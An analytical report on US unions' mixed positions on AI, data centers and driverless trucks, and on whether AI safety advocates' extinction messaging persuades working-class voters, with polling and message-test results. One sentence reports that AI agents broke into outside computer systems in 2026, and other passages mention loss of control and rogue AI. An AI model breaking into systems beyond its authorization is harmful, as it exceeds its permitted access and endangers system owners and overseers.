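The Teamsters, whose 1.3 million members include many truck and delivery drivers, have asked state lawmakers to require a human operator in self-driving trucks, which goes further than asking for a say. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Mills Rodrigo that the union does not oppose technology that improves work or creates jobs, but objects when a company's only aim is to eliminate labor costs and workers get no share of the gains.

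The clearest case of a union trying to stop a use of AI is the push to require a human driver on board self-driving trucks. A truck that still needs a driver saves its owner little in wages, so the requirement would remove much of the reason to buy one. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2023 and again in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed both. He said the 2023 bill was unnecessary because state regulators already had the power to set safety rules. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

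The union has since taken the demand to Washington. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports that Sean O'Brien, the Teamsters' president, wants the federal government to require a safety driver in robotaxis. O'Brien used to support Sanders and has recently become closer to Trump. He might find help on the right, since Hawley has also said that only humans should drive cars and trucks.

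Unions in California have had more success with modest demands. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed two bills backed by SAG-AFTRA on digital copies of performers. One voids some contract terms that would let a company use such a copy without clearly describing how it will be used. But in October 2025 he vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, a bill from the state's labor federation that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire someone. In a later AFL-CIO poll, voters supported that idea almost unanimously. Democratic governors have been a serious obstacle to the AI bills unions want, even in states where unions are among the party's most important allies.

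### Who wants data centers

In April 2026, leaders of several large unions appeared with Sanders in Washington as he campaigned for his data center moratorium. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous". Shawn Fain, the president of the United Auto Workers, said that a few billionaires wanted all the profits and that the working class had to get its fair share.

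The event made unions look more united behind Sanders than they were. According to Bloomberg Law, about half a dozen of the leaders were from AFL-CIO unions, and only two of them, the heads of National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants, explicitly supported slowing construction. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), said later that she had stood with Sanders but had not called for the moratorium. Fain complained about who gets the profits, and he has pressed for a 32-hour work week, which AI could make easier to achieve.

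A month later, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which has about 900,000 members, told them to urge Congress to oppose any ban on data center construction. The union argued in a memo that bans would eliminate opportunities for union workers and stunt growth in communities across the country. It wanted strong labor standards on the projects instead.

Construction unions have become business partners of the technology companies. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March to train workers and improve labor standards. It expanded an existing partnership with Microsoft in April, and reached a labor agreement for a data center campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan. The companies get skilled workers and local allies. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on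 AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) describes town meetings where union members were sometimes the only people to speak in favor of a project. In Joliet, Illinois, one resident complained that union members had bullied people on their way in.

Unions fight hard for data centers because the work is concentrated in certain trades and places, even though data centers make up only about 2.3% of American construction spending. (The press has also reported a figure of nearly 30%, but it probably describes a narrower category.) Levy reports that data centers provide at least half of the hours worked by the IBEW's local in the Washington area and at least 40% of those worked by building trades members around Columbus, Ohio. After four years without taking on apprentices, a boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania was assembling a class of more than 200, largely because data centers need power plants.

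Construction workers also have few alternatives to data center work. *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) notes that private spending on nonresidential construction, excluding data centers, fell nearly 8% in the year to June 2026. A data center delay that doesn't affect an office worker may put an electrician on unemployment.

Most of the unions' positions make sense in light of what their members do for a living:

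| Union | What AI means for its members | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians and pipefitters | Years of work on data centers and power plants | Against a moratorium |
| Teamsters | Trucks and taxis that need no driver | Require a human in the vehicle |
| National Nurses United | Unsafe staffing, surveillance, software that replaces clinical judgment | For a moratorium |
| Writers and actors | Software that imitates their work or appearance | Consent, credit and pay |
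| American Federation of Teachers | New tools in the classroom | Safeguards, but no moratorium |

But jobs don't explain every difference between unions. The American Association of University Professors endorsed the moratorium and the AFT, with which it is affiliated, did not, even though professors and schoolteachers do fairly similar work. Flight attendants are in little danger of losing their jobs to a language model, yet their president, Sara Nelson, has been one of the most vocal advocates of slowing AI down. Bloomberg Law reported in June that her union had not formally endorsed Sanders's bill, but in August Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, listed the union among the bill's supporters. Leaders' politics must account for some of these differences.

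The AFT has interests on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are putting $23 million over five years into a program to train teachers in AI, including an academy in New York. But in September 2026, AFT president Weingarten called for strict safety policy and said that warnings of rogue AI dominating or even extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction," according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. The companies' money has not kept her from criticizing the technology strongly, though critics could reasonably ask whether the union would also support limits that hurt its partners.

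### Maine and other statehouses

In 2026, labor unions in Maine supported a Democratic bill to study possible restrictions on data centers, but they withdrew their support after lawmakers amended it to include a temporary ban on new ones. Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill.

Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's construction unions, said the bill had become a "partisan litmus test", and he resented hearing lawmakers dismiss a project because it would create only temporary jobs (Plautz, 2026, *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*). "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs," he said. Electricians move from one project to the next, so counting only permanent jobs would make all construction work look worthless.

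The unions' withdrawal may not have caused the veto. Labor's role was clearer in Colorado. State senator Cathy Kipp, a Democrat, wanted clean energy requirements and other restrictions on data centers, and added tax incentives to her bill to win over the unions. A labor coalition that included the state AFL-CIO still argued that the bill would make Colorado the hardest state to build in and push projects into Wyoming. Kipp withdrew it days before the session ended, telling Plautz, "This was never going to get through without labor support."

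| State | Proposal | Unions' position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (2023 and 2024) | Human operator in self-driving trucks | Teamsters for it | Governor vetoed both bills |
| Colorado (2025) | Similar bill | Teamsters for it | Governor vetoed it |
| Maine (2026) | Temporary ban on new data centers | Construction unions against it | Governor vetoed it |
| Colorado (2026) | Clean energy rules for data centers | Labor coalition against it | Sponsor withdrew it |
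| Illinois and Pennsylvania (2026) | Rules for data centers | Construction unions against them | Bills failed |
| New Jersey (2026) | Wage or labor standards as a condition of tax breaks | Carpenters for it | Lawmakers advanced it quickly |

In these examples, unions were more successful at stopping limits on AI's infrastructure than at passing limits on its use, partly because blocking a bill is generally easier than passing one. Technology companies also sided with unions against data center rules but opposed their efforts to keep drivers in trucks. New Jersey's bill passed easily because it gave unions something without stopping construction.

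Unions may be losing their ability to block limits on data centers as the centers become less popular. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* reports that Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, imposed the first statewide moratorium in July 2026. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, who had celebrated Amazon's investment in the state a year earlier, signed an order with strict rules for the industry soon afterward. But union leaders had helped Shapiro write the standards he proposed in May, which would require developers to pay the prevailing wage, submit training plans and create at least 200 construction jobs.

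### The federal permitting law

The dispute reached Congress after the midterm elections. On November 30, 2026, protesters went to the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, to oppose the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The House passed the bill the next day by 249 to 176, and Trump signed it on December 3.

The law makes it easier to build energy projects and other infrastructure, including data centers. It limits the length and scope of federal environmental reviews and restricts lawsuits against approved projects. *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) adds that the law protects existing permits, which matters to wind and solar developers who fear the Trump administration will cancel theirs. The law also expands federal power to approve large transmission lines. Critics interviewed for *Congress’s Permitting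 Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’ to the AI Data Center* (Chow, 2026) said it would help companies build data centers that run on gas.

In return, data centers have to pay more of the costs they create. Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026) describes the law as making new AI data centers cover added electricity costs. That description may be too broad. In Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the sponsors promise only that data centers will pay all their associated transmission costs, meaning the cost of the lines and equipment that carry power to them. Data centers can also raise bills by competing with households for a limited supply of electricity, and paying for a power line would not prevent that. The sponsors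 expect the law to solve this problem by getting more power plants built. Whitehouse (2026), in *On the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act*, predicts savings of more than $10 billion a year for consumers and over 100,000 jobs, most of them union jobs, though he is one of the bill's four sponsors and has reason to be optimistic.

Unions split over the permitting reform bill. The building trades, the IBEW, the pipefitters, the Teamsters and the national AFL-CIO supported it, while the National Education Association, the flight attendants and the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which represents West Coast dockworkers, opposed it (McIntosh 2026, *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform*). National Nurses United and several public-employee unions also opposed it, according to Johnson (2026), in *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA*, who says the bill threatens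 tens of thousands of federal jobs. Those jobs are presumably at risk because shorter reviews need fewer reviewers.

The two letters against the bill that Johnson published are milder than his description of it. The ILWU accepted the need for efficient permitting, but objected that residents would have less time and fewer legal means to challenge a project. It also regretted that the bill omitted an amendment by three Democratic senators to keep data centers out of national forests and other federal land. The union has previously condemned the use of AI to replace workers, but its letter doesn't mention automation. Nelson, writing for the flight attendants, asked Congress to start again in January with minimum standards for jobs and the environment, and open negotiations between companies and communities.

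The AFL-CIO supported a law that speeds up data center construction and makes data centers pay some costs, which is close to what its member unions had agreed to demand at their convention in June. Its support is more revealing than that of the building trades, whose members will build the data centers, because the federation also represents flight attendants, nurses and teachers and could have stayed neutral.

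### Slower AI, or a say and a share

At that convention in Minneapolis, the AFL-CIO's unions passed a resolution telling politicians that they could stand with Big Tech or with working people but not both. The resolution's demands were much more moderate. According to Bloomberg Law, the unions wanted technology companies to build data centers with union labor and pay their share of energy and water costs, and wanted employers to disclose when they use AI in hiring. These demands assume that construction will go ahead.

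Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reports that Chrissy Lynch, the president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, and other leaders rejected the Sanders moratorium. Lynch called data centers "part of our digital infrastructure" and said that hospitals and universities need them. She also wanted regulation soon, and dismissed an executive order by Newsom because it promised more research and no action. Nelson thought the resolution did not go far enough. She wanted all the unions to meet and work out a common approach to AI, instead of reacting to each new use with another labor provision.

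Unions' lobbying in Congress follows the same pattern. In spring 2026, the AFL-CIO, its technology institute and several of its largest service unions signed a letter asking Congress to put workers at the center of any federal AI law (full text in Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The signatories wanted federal protections to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could add stronger ones, and they opposed Trump's attempts to override state laws. They were concerned with discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and economic security. They did not ask for a pause or mention data centers, which probably made it easier for the AFL-CIO to sign. None of the big construction unions signed in their own name.

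The Future of Life Institute, a group that worries about AI escaping human control, signed the letter after it went to Congress. Its support suggests that AI safety advocates and unions can agree to oppose preemption, even though the letter did not mention dangerous future systems.

After the midterms, Shuler and the leaders of Congress's labor caucus announced their priorities for the new session. Gruenberg (2026), in *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress*, reports that the PRO Act and a higher minimum wage came first. In her speech, Shuler put AI third, after the cost of living and corporate power. "No robot bosses. No spying bosses," she said, and she called for workers to share in the wealth. Unions will have many allies in the new Congress, including at least three dozen House and Senate members who belong to unions. But if those allies have time for only one hard fight, it will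 probably be over the right to organize.

British unions want much the same from AI law. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's national union federation, published a complete draft bill in April 2024. Employers would have to assess the risks of an AI system and consult workers before using it to make important decisions about them. Workers could demand a personal explanation and a human review, and the bill would restrict software intended to detect people's emotions. Parliament has not passed it. The draft would not slow AI development, so the influence of American construction unions can't be the only reason the AFL-CIO prefers having a say in AI to halting it. Unions exist to bargain with employers, and they naturally treat AI as one more thing to bargain over.

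Mills Rodrigo thinks American unions have held back. He notes in his 2026 article that executives have openly predicted the end of whole classes of jobs and that employers already cite AI when they lay people off, yet people who live near data centers have led the most visible opposition. He blames the building trades' interest in construction, partnerships like the AFT's, and the stock market's heavy dependence on AI companies, since many workers now have savings in the market. He argues that unions will be unable to use the public's anger unless they settle their differences or the federation defies some of its most powerful members.

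Union leaders disagree about data centers. In August 2026, Don Slaiman argued in The New York Times that people who want to keep streaming films and banking online should accept data centers. Slaiman is the political coordinator of the IBEW's Washington-area local, whose members wire the buildings. Tyler Turner replied in The Guardian that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. Turner is the president of a union of office workers who do the kind of clerical work that AI handles well.

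Shuler says the choice is false because good policy can serve both construction workers and the communities around them. That argument works for disputes about water or noise, which a company can fix. It doesn't help an office worker whose job the finished data center will automate, even if the people who built it were paid well.

Mark McManus, the president of the pipefitters' union, told Levy more bluntly that if his members refused to build data centers, "the data centers would still be getting built." He is probably right. His union estimates that it has members on more than 90% of the country's data center projects, but a contractors' association suggests that only about a third of the workers on such projects are unionized, so companies could find other people for much of the work. But a law, unlike a boycott, would bind every builder, and Kipp's experience in Colorado suggests that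 unions can decide whether such a law passes.

Jacobin favors a middle course, in which construction unions could use the industry's unpopularity to demand more from AI companies, including job protection and a share of the profits. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's construction unions, already similarly advises towns to ask for school funding or changes to a project instead of simply refusing it. But so far, the building trades' deals with OpenAI and Microsoft, as Plautz and Levy describe them, cover training, apprenticeships and standards on construction sites. These deals would not help the truckers and clerks whose work the companies hope to automate.

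## Do AI safety advocates' arguments reach working-class voters or put them off?

AI safety advocates want to slow or stop work on the most advanced AI systems, and most unions do not. Experiments suggest that the advocates' main argument, the danger of human extinction, moves the public less than talk of jobs or children does. But nobody seems to have shown that it puts off working-class people more than it puts off graduates.

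### How advocates talk

For years, most of the AI safety movement hardly addressed voters. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in Transformer, describes a field that worked through long, dense blog posts and closed meetings between researchers, executives and policymakers. Advocates kept quiet because they feared that publicity would start a race to build the systems they wanted to prevent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* did help inspire the founding of OpenAI.

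Some advocates still aim mainly at officials, with a strategy that leaves out working-class voters. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that good safety practices already exist and that governments don't enforce them because too few of the most influential policymakers, a group of perhaps 100 to 1,000 people, believe there is a problem.

When advocates do address the public, they often rely on the authority of experts. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, in which leading researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Advocates also often put percentages on the chance of catastrophe and use terms that mean little to outsiders, such as "alignment" (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). At a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March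 2026, one sign read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID". Few passers-by can have understood the reference to OpenAI's brief firing of Sam Altman in 2023.

But jargon can't be the whole problem. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a title anyone can understand, and Soares has toured the country with it.

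### Who the advocates are

Transformer reported that the March protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Few women work in the field, especially in technical jobs. Yet *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), by Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI, reports that women are 2.2 times more concerned about AI than men.

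Transformer gives no figures for advocates' education, but a field of researchers, laboratory staff and policy analysts presumably consists mostly of graduates. The field is also closely tied to effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to decide how to do the most good and has recruited heavily at universities. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's big mistakes, the main complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity.

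But the bluntest form of the extinction argument has recruited at least one outsider. John Sherman, who runs an advocacy group called the AI Risk Network, spent decades in television and video production in Baltimore. He says he knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 magazine article by Yudkowsky, which predicted that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone on Earth.

Even Transformer's criticism of the AI safety movement as too narrow barely mentions class. The people it lists as missing are first-generation college graduates, women humiliated by fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi. Its example of a typical Ohio family has a father in a white-collar job.

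### What Seismic's surveys found

In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But when asked about specific effects, 60% were concerned that AI would replace human relationships and 57% that it would cause mass unemployment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written partly by Seismic staff, reports that people with lower incomes were substantially more concerned than average about AI's negative effects. The American polls on education and income show a smaller difference.

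Extinction's rank is harder to establish. Transformer reports that Seismic's poll put existential risk (the danger of human extinction or something nearly as bad) last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. This probably refers to a separate Seismic test of campaign messages, which measured what would get people to act, not what worried them. The summary of that test also calls existential risk the weakest theme in all groups, but the detailed results show that it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

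Advocates also circulate a more doubtful claim, that Seismic found concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues describe such concern as steady at around 60% across various polls, citing Seismic's own report as one of them. A change in the question could easily produce a drop of that size, so the reported fall is poor evidence that the public has heard the warnings and stopped believing them. If 60% is about right, people worry as much about losing control of AI as about losing jobs to it.

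Fewer people fear that AI will cause human extinction than fear losing control of it. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, while 16% chose AI. The Decoder reports a similar result from an Anthropic survey, in which Americans worried far more about people misusing AI than about AI going rogue.

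AI may have become a higher public concern since Seismic's survey. In a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reported in June 2026, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). Asking about the future favors AI over problems people already have, so the result isn't directly comparable with Seismic's. In Sweden, Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026), based on a survey done with Seismic, found that people expected AI to make almost every social problem worse and were gloomier than people in the five countries had been a year earlier.

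Seismic also looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilize. Its researchers asked 15 questions designed to divide opinion, sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers, and picked out five that combined concern about AI with a habit of civic action. Of the five, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who tend to be highly educated and have mid-level white-collar jobs, and the "World Guardians", who are older and more affluent than average. Seismic wants advocates to talk about everyday harms, but the audience it recommends is mostly not working class, partly because it looked for people who already vote, protest and sign petitions, and they tend to be better off.

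### Testing the messages

In extinction framing, advocates argue that regulation is needed because advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. In everyday-harm framing, they point to present or near harms, such as lost jobs, surveillance and harm to children.

In October 2025, Seismic surveyed 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 15 questions showed four messages chosen at random, and respondents picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about three times on average, which let the researchers estimate how strongly people preferred one to another.

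Messages about jobs did best on average. The three messages about children did almost as well and were the most consistent, all working about equally well. Messages about existential risk did worst on average.

These scores are relative, so a message can come last and still persuade people. They may also depend heavily on wording, because each theme had only three messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the whole theme's score. Without it, the theme would have scored zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Weak wording could also have lowered the extinction messages' scores, although Trippenbach and colleagues think a message's theme mattered more than its style.

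The messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. AI safety advocates also warn that AI could help someone build such weapons, so people who are unmoved by the risk of extinction may still care about other catastrophes the advocates describe.

A British trial came closer to measuring what people do. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, wrote on the funding site Manifund that it planned to present different AI harms to different people, then measure their intentions and concrete steps such as signing a petition. The March 2026 trial was randomized and included 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, relationship harms 38 and human extinction 14. The index is presumably scaled so that the highest-scoring theme gets 100, in which case the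 14 doesn't mean that the extinction message made 14% of people willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Extinction came last in both countries, but jobs did much better in the American test. Seismic did not test an environmental theme, which was the strongest in Britain. Its respondents were also predicting their own behavior, and its focus groups suggest that those predictions may overstate how much the jobs theme would move people to act. Participants cared a great deal about work but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. That fits the polls in which working-class voters favored retraining above every other policy, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes that fear of unemployment will bring people out to protest.

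Neither experiment compares people by education or income in its main results. Seismic weighted its sample by education, but Trippenbach and colleagues discuss the results by age, sex, parenthood and vote. So the claim that extinction framing alienates the working class in particular is untested.

The indirect evidence leans against it. If nearly every group put existential risk at or near the bottom, many graduates must have done so too. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why the argument fails:

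- People avoid reminders of death.
- They underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and so how quickly AI could improve.
- They respond less to dangers with no connection to their own experience.

None of these is a working-class trait, and the paper notes that even highly educated people misjudge exponential growth. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey also found that people outside the elite preferred safety over innovation more strongly than elites did, though that comparison was shaky.

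Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the psychological account from research on other subjects. Avoidance of death seems the weakest of the three reasons. More than half of YouGov's respondents chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction, and anti-nuclear campaigns have drawn enormous crowds. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in the 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. If so, the obstacle is that people can't picture an AI disaster, and events could change that. Both experiments took place before the public learned in the summer and fall of 2026 that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, so a test run now might give a different result.

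### Unheard, rejected or ranked low

When an argument hasn't moved voters, they may never have heard it, they may have heard it and found it unconvincing, or they may have accepted it but cared more about something else. Advocates often fail to distinguish these explanations, though each calls for a different response.

| Explanation | What people would do after hearing the argument | What advocates would need to change |
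|---|---|---|
| They have not heard it | Become more worried, and stay more worried weeks later | How many people they reach |
| They reject it | Remain unconvinced, or trust the speaker less | The argument or the messenger |
| They accept it but rank it low | Agree that the danger is real, then choose other issues | What they connect it to |

Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that most people haven't heard about the risk of extinction from AI. Alfour devised a plan for ControlAI, a campaign group, to explain the danger directly to legislators, and complains that other organizations worry about respectability when ignorance is the real obstacle. Search data fits this view. Few people worldwide have searched Google for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped whenever the news covered a death linked to a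 chatbot. But people who had heard of the danger and dismissed it wouldn't search for it either.

Better evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe, which suggests that most did not reject the argument when they read it. Their concern about immediate harms did not fall, which is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from everyday problems.

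Trippenbach and colleagues cite several surveys in which the public thought catastrophic AI risks unlikely, which is some evidence that people reject safety advocates' arguments. But people can still want protection from a risk they think unlikely, as people who buy fire insurance do.

Existing results suggest that the public as a whole accepts the danger, at least loosely, but ranks it low. Around 60% express concern about loss of control when a pollster raises it, yet AI placed low on Seismic's list of problems, and extinction came last when people had to choose among messages. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found a similar pattern for extinction in general. Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing it. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but participants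 thought the chance would have to be higher before prevention became the top priority. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, makes the same point about people who worry more about present harms. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he told Transformer, referring to the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

The explanation could still differ by class. People with low incomes are less likely to have heard much about AI, so ignorance may account for more of their indifference, while graduates may have heard the argument and dismissed it. A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this. Researchers would recruit large numbers of people with and without degrees, ask what they already knew, and randomly assign them to read about extinction, an everyday harm or something unrelated. Afterwards, and again a month later, they would ask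 how likely the danger was, how it ranked against other issues, and whether the person would sign a petition. To test whether the messenger alienates non-graduates, they would also vary the speaker and see whether non-graduates believed an electrician but not a San Francisco researcher making the same argument.

### The case for taking side roads

McCoy and Sherman want advocates to start with what people already care about. "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination," Sherman told Transformer. His goal is still to prevent extinction, but he would first appeal to parents worried about their children and neighbors worried about a data center. He also wants local people to make the case, because he thinks an advocate from San Francisco comes across to residents as an outsider who doesn't speak their language.

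McCoy's argument is more about power. He says Congress will eventually act on AI, and the groups that show up in large numbers will decide what it does. Because the AI industry will always have more money than safety advocates, he argues, advocates need allies with votes. He thinks problems involving jobs, surveillance, children and data centers have the same cause, a small group of billionaires and executives who answer to nobody, and that fear of extinction is another way of seeing it.

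Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks building a mass movement would be a mistake. In his view, a movement that took up everyone's complaints would end up dropping existential risk, which it was meant to prevent. The demands that attract supporters, such as data center moratoriums and child safety laws, don't necessarily make good policy. He believes advocates have two assets, the credibility of their experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. But he concedes that there is a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution to it.

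Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public around everyday harms, cite Leicht approvingly on the danger of a movement focused narrowly on AI safety. But they disagree with him about whether a broader movement could do better.

### Do the side roads lead there?

Campaigners report that people outside the field are open to the subject. Akshyae Singh, who trains online video makers to talk about AI safety, says that his parents and many other people understand the catastrophic risks when he explains them. Such reports are encouraging but may overstate this openness, because people tend to be polite to enthusiasts, and enthusiasts remember the conversations that went well. Door-to-door canvassing would provide better evidence if campaigners picked the doors at random and checked weeks later whether the people they had met thought or acted differently from neighbors they had not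 visited.

McCoy also expects the people whom AI hurts most to fight hardest, but Seismic's results don't support this. The World Guardians feel their own jobs are fairly safe, yet they sign petitions and vote at high rates. Being hurt gives people a reason to act, but not spare time or political experience.

His idea that everyday worries and the fear of extinction share a cause has some support. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that Americans rated authoritarian control among the three most worrying of 16 AI issues, along with misinformation and scams. But concentrated power and uncontrollable machines are separate problems, since a publicly owned laboratory could also lose control of its AI. Voters who mainly resent the billionaires might settle for a share of the profits, even if that risk remained.

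Congress's record partly supports Leicht's fear. Hawley's GUARD Act, on children's use of chatbots, passed committee easily, while his bill on testing advanced AI systems stalled. The December permitting law is a stronger example. It may help with electricity bills, but it also makes data centers easier to build, which makes it worse than no law for someone who fears advanced AI.

The populist politicians, however, still address the larger danger of losing control of AI. Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026, a month before he announced his data center moratorium, and later prepared his ban on AI that surpasses humans. Hawley's testing bill covers loss of control as well as jobs. That danger seems to drop out of bills later, when they need votes from legislators who care only about the popular parts.

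Leicht's worry about credibility is also reasonable. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want AI shut down. But his remark was about extinction, not jobs or electricity bills, so keeping the movement small and focused on extinction would not prevent such embarrassments.

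Quiet persuasion hasn't produced much binding law either. ControlAI's small team persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, which shows that some politicians will listen to a frank argument about extinction. But support from individual legislators is still far from a statute. In the United States, AI companies' safety commitments to the White House are voluntary. The vague public support that Leicht counts on has little force unless it affects votes.

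Much depends on which related issue advocates campaign on. Anger about children harmed by chatbots could lead to rules that also cover graver dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues give testing before release, independent audits and legal liability as examples, though they warn that politicians might stop at age limits. Opposition to data centers could slow advanced AI directly, because companies need the computing power, but some neighbors would drop their objections for a large enough rebate. Fear of losing work fits the advocates' goal least well. Retraining, advance notice of layoffs and a share of the profits would help truck drivers and clerks, but a company could provide all three and still build the system that advocates fear most.

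## What happened when AI safety groups sought a popular base?

In 2026, AI safety groups sought the ordinary supporters they lacked. The Center for AI Safety helped set up a protest group, and the Future of Life Institute recruited union and church leaders to support a joint declaration. Both quickly found famous allies, but neither has shown that many working-class people joined them. At the best-reported protest, residents had organized before the national group arrived.

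### How Humans First began

The idea for Humans First came from Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who covered technology for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast. Like Josh Hawley, Allen sees transhumanism as a threat to ordinary people. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, he never believed AI would destroy humanity, but he thought the warnings from people who did were strong enough to build a movement on, even if exaggerated.

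Allen says that in the summer of 2025 he began discussing a new organization with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety. In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague incorporated it in California. The center lent the group startup money, which the group was to repay from donations.

The center's staff also looked for someone to lead the group's conservative half. They asked Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, and he recommended Amy Kremer. She had organized some of the first rallies of the Tea Party, the conservative movement against taxes and government overreach that began in 2009. She later helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Conservatives seemed reachable. In an AI Policy Institute poll that Kremer cites, 77% of Republicans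 and 82% of Democrats wanted regulatory guardrails on AI.

So the founders looked for supporters by party rather than class. A conservative base would include many people without degrees, but also many business owners and affluent retirees.

Humans First launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan group, with Kremer leading its right coalition and Alexander McCoy its left. It held at least nine town halls that month, starting in Florida. There, Kremer led a group to the House speaker's office to demand a vote on Governor DeSantis's AI bill of rights, which had passed the state Senate. The speaker said he would not schedule one.

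The New York town hall, in a church on the Upper West Side, drew more than 50 people. The independent newsletter Spitfire News describes a mostly liberal audience that included an engineering student, a therapist, a teacher and a man who came because he had read Yudkowsky and Soares's book. These are only the people one reporter met, but they sound like the educated audience that AI safety advocates already had.

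### The April split

A month after the New York meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the left and the right use different words and work in completely different ways, so the joint group "just wasn't going to work".

Transformer suspects another reason. Some of Trump's allies had attacked the group's links to liberal donors, and Trump tends to distrust organizations friendly with Democrats. A purely conservative group would have a better chance of being heard at the White House.

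Humans First lost some of its leaders because of the change. Allen left because he had wanted a movement outside both parties. McCoy helped plan a separate group for the left before quitting too. As of August, that group was still not independent. Kremer meanwhile hired six advisers and staff, many of whom had worked in pro-Trump politics.

### The letter to Trump

In May, Humans First sent Trump its letter asking him to require government approval of the most powerful AI models before release. The group compared these models to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls strictly, and warned that the models could soon help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure. Of all the group's demands, pre-release approval was the closest to what AI safety advocates want.

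About three dozen of the signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also signed, so some of the other signers were already involved in the AI debate. The church leaders presumably have working-class people in their congregations, but their signatures don't show what their congregations think.

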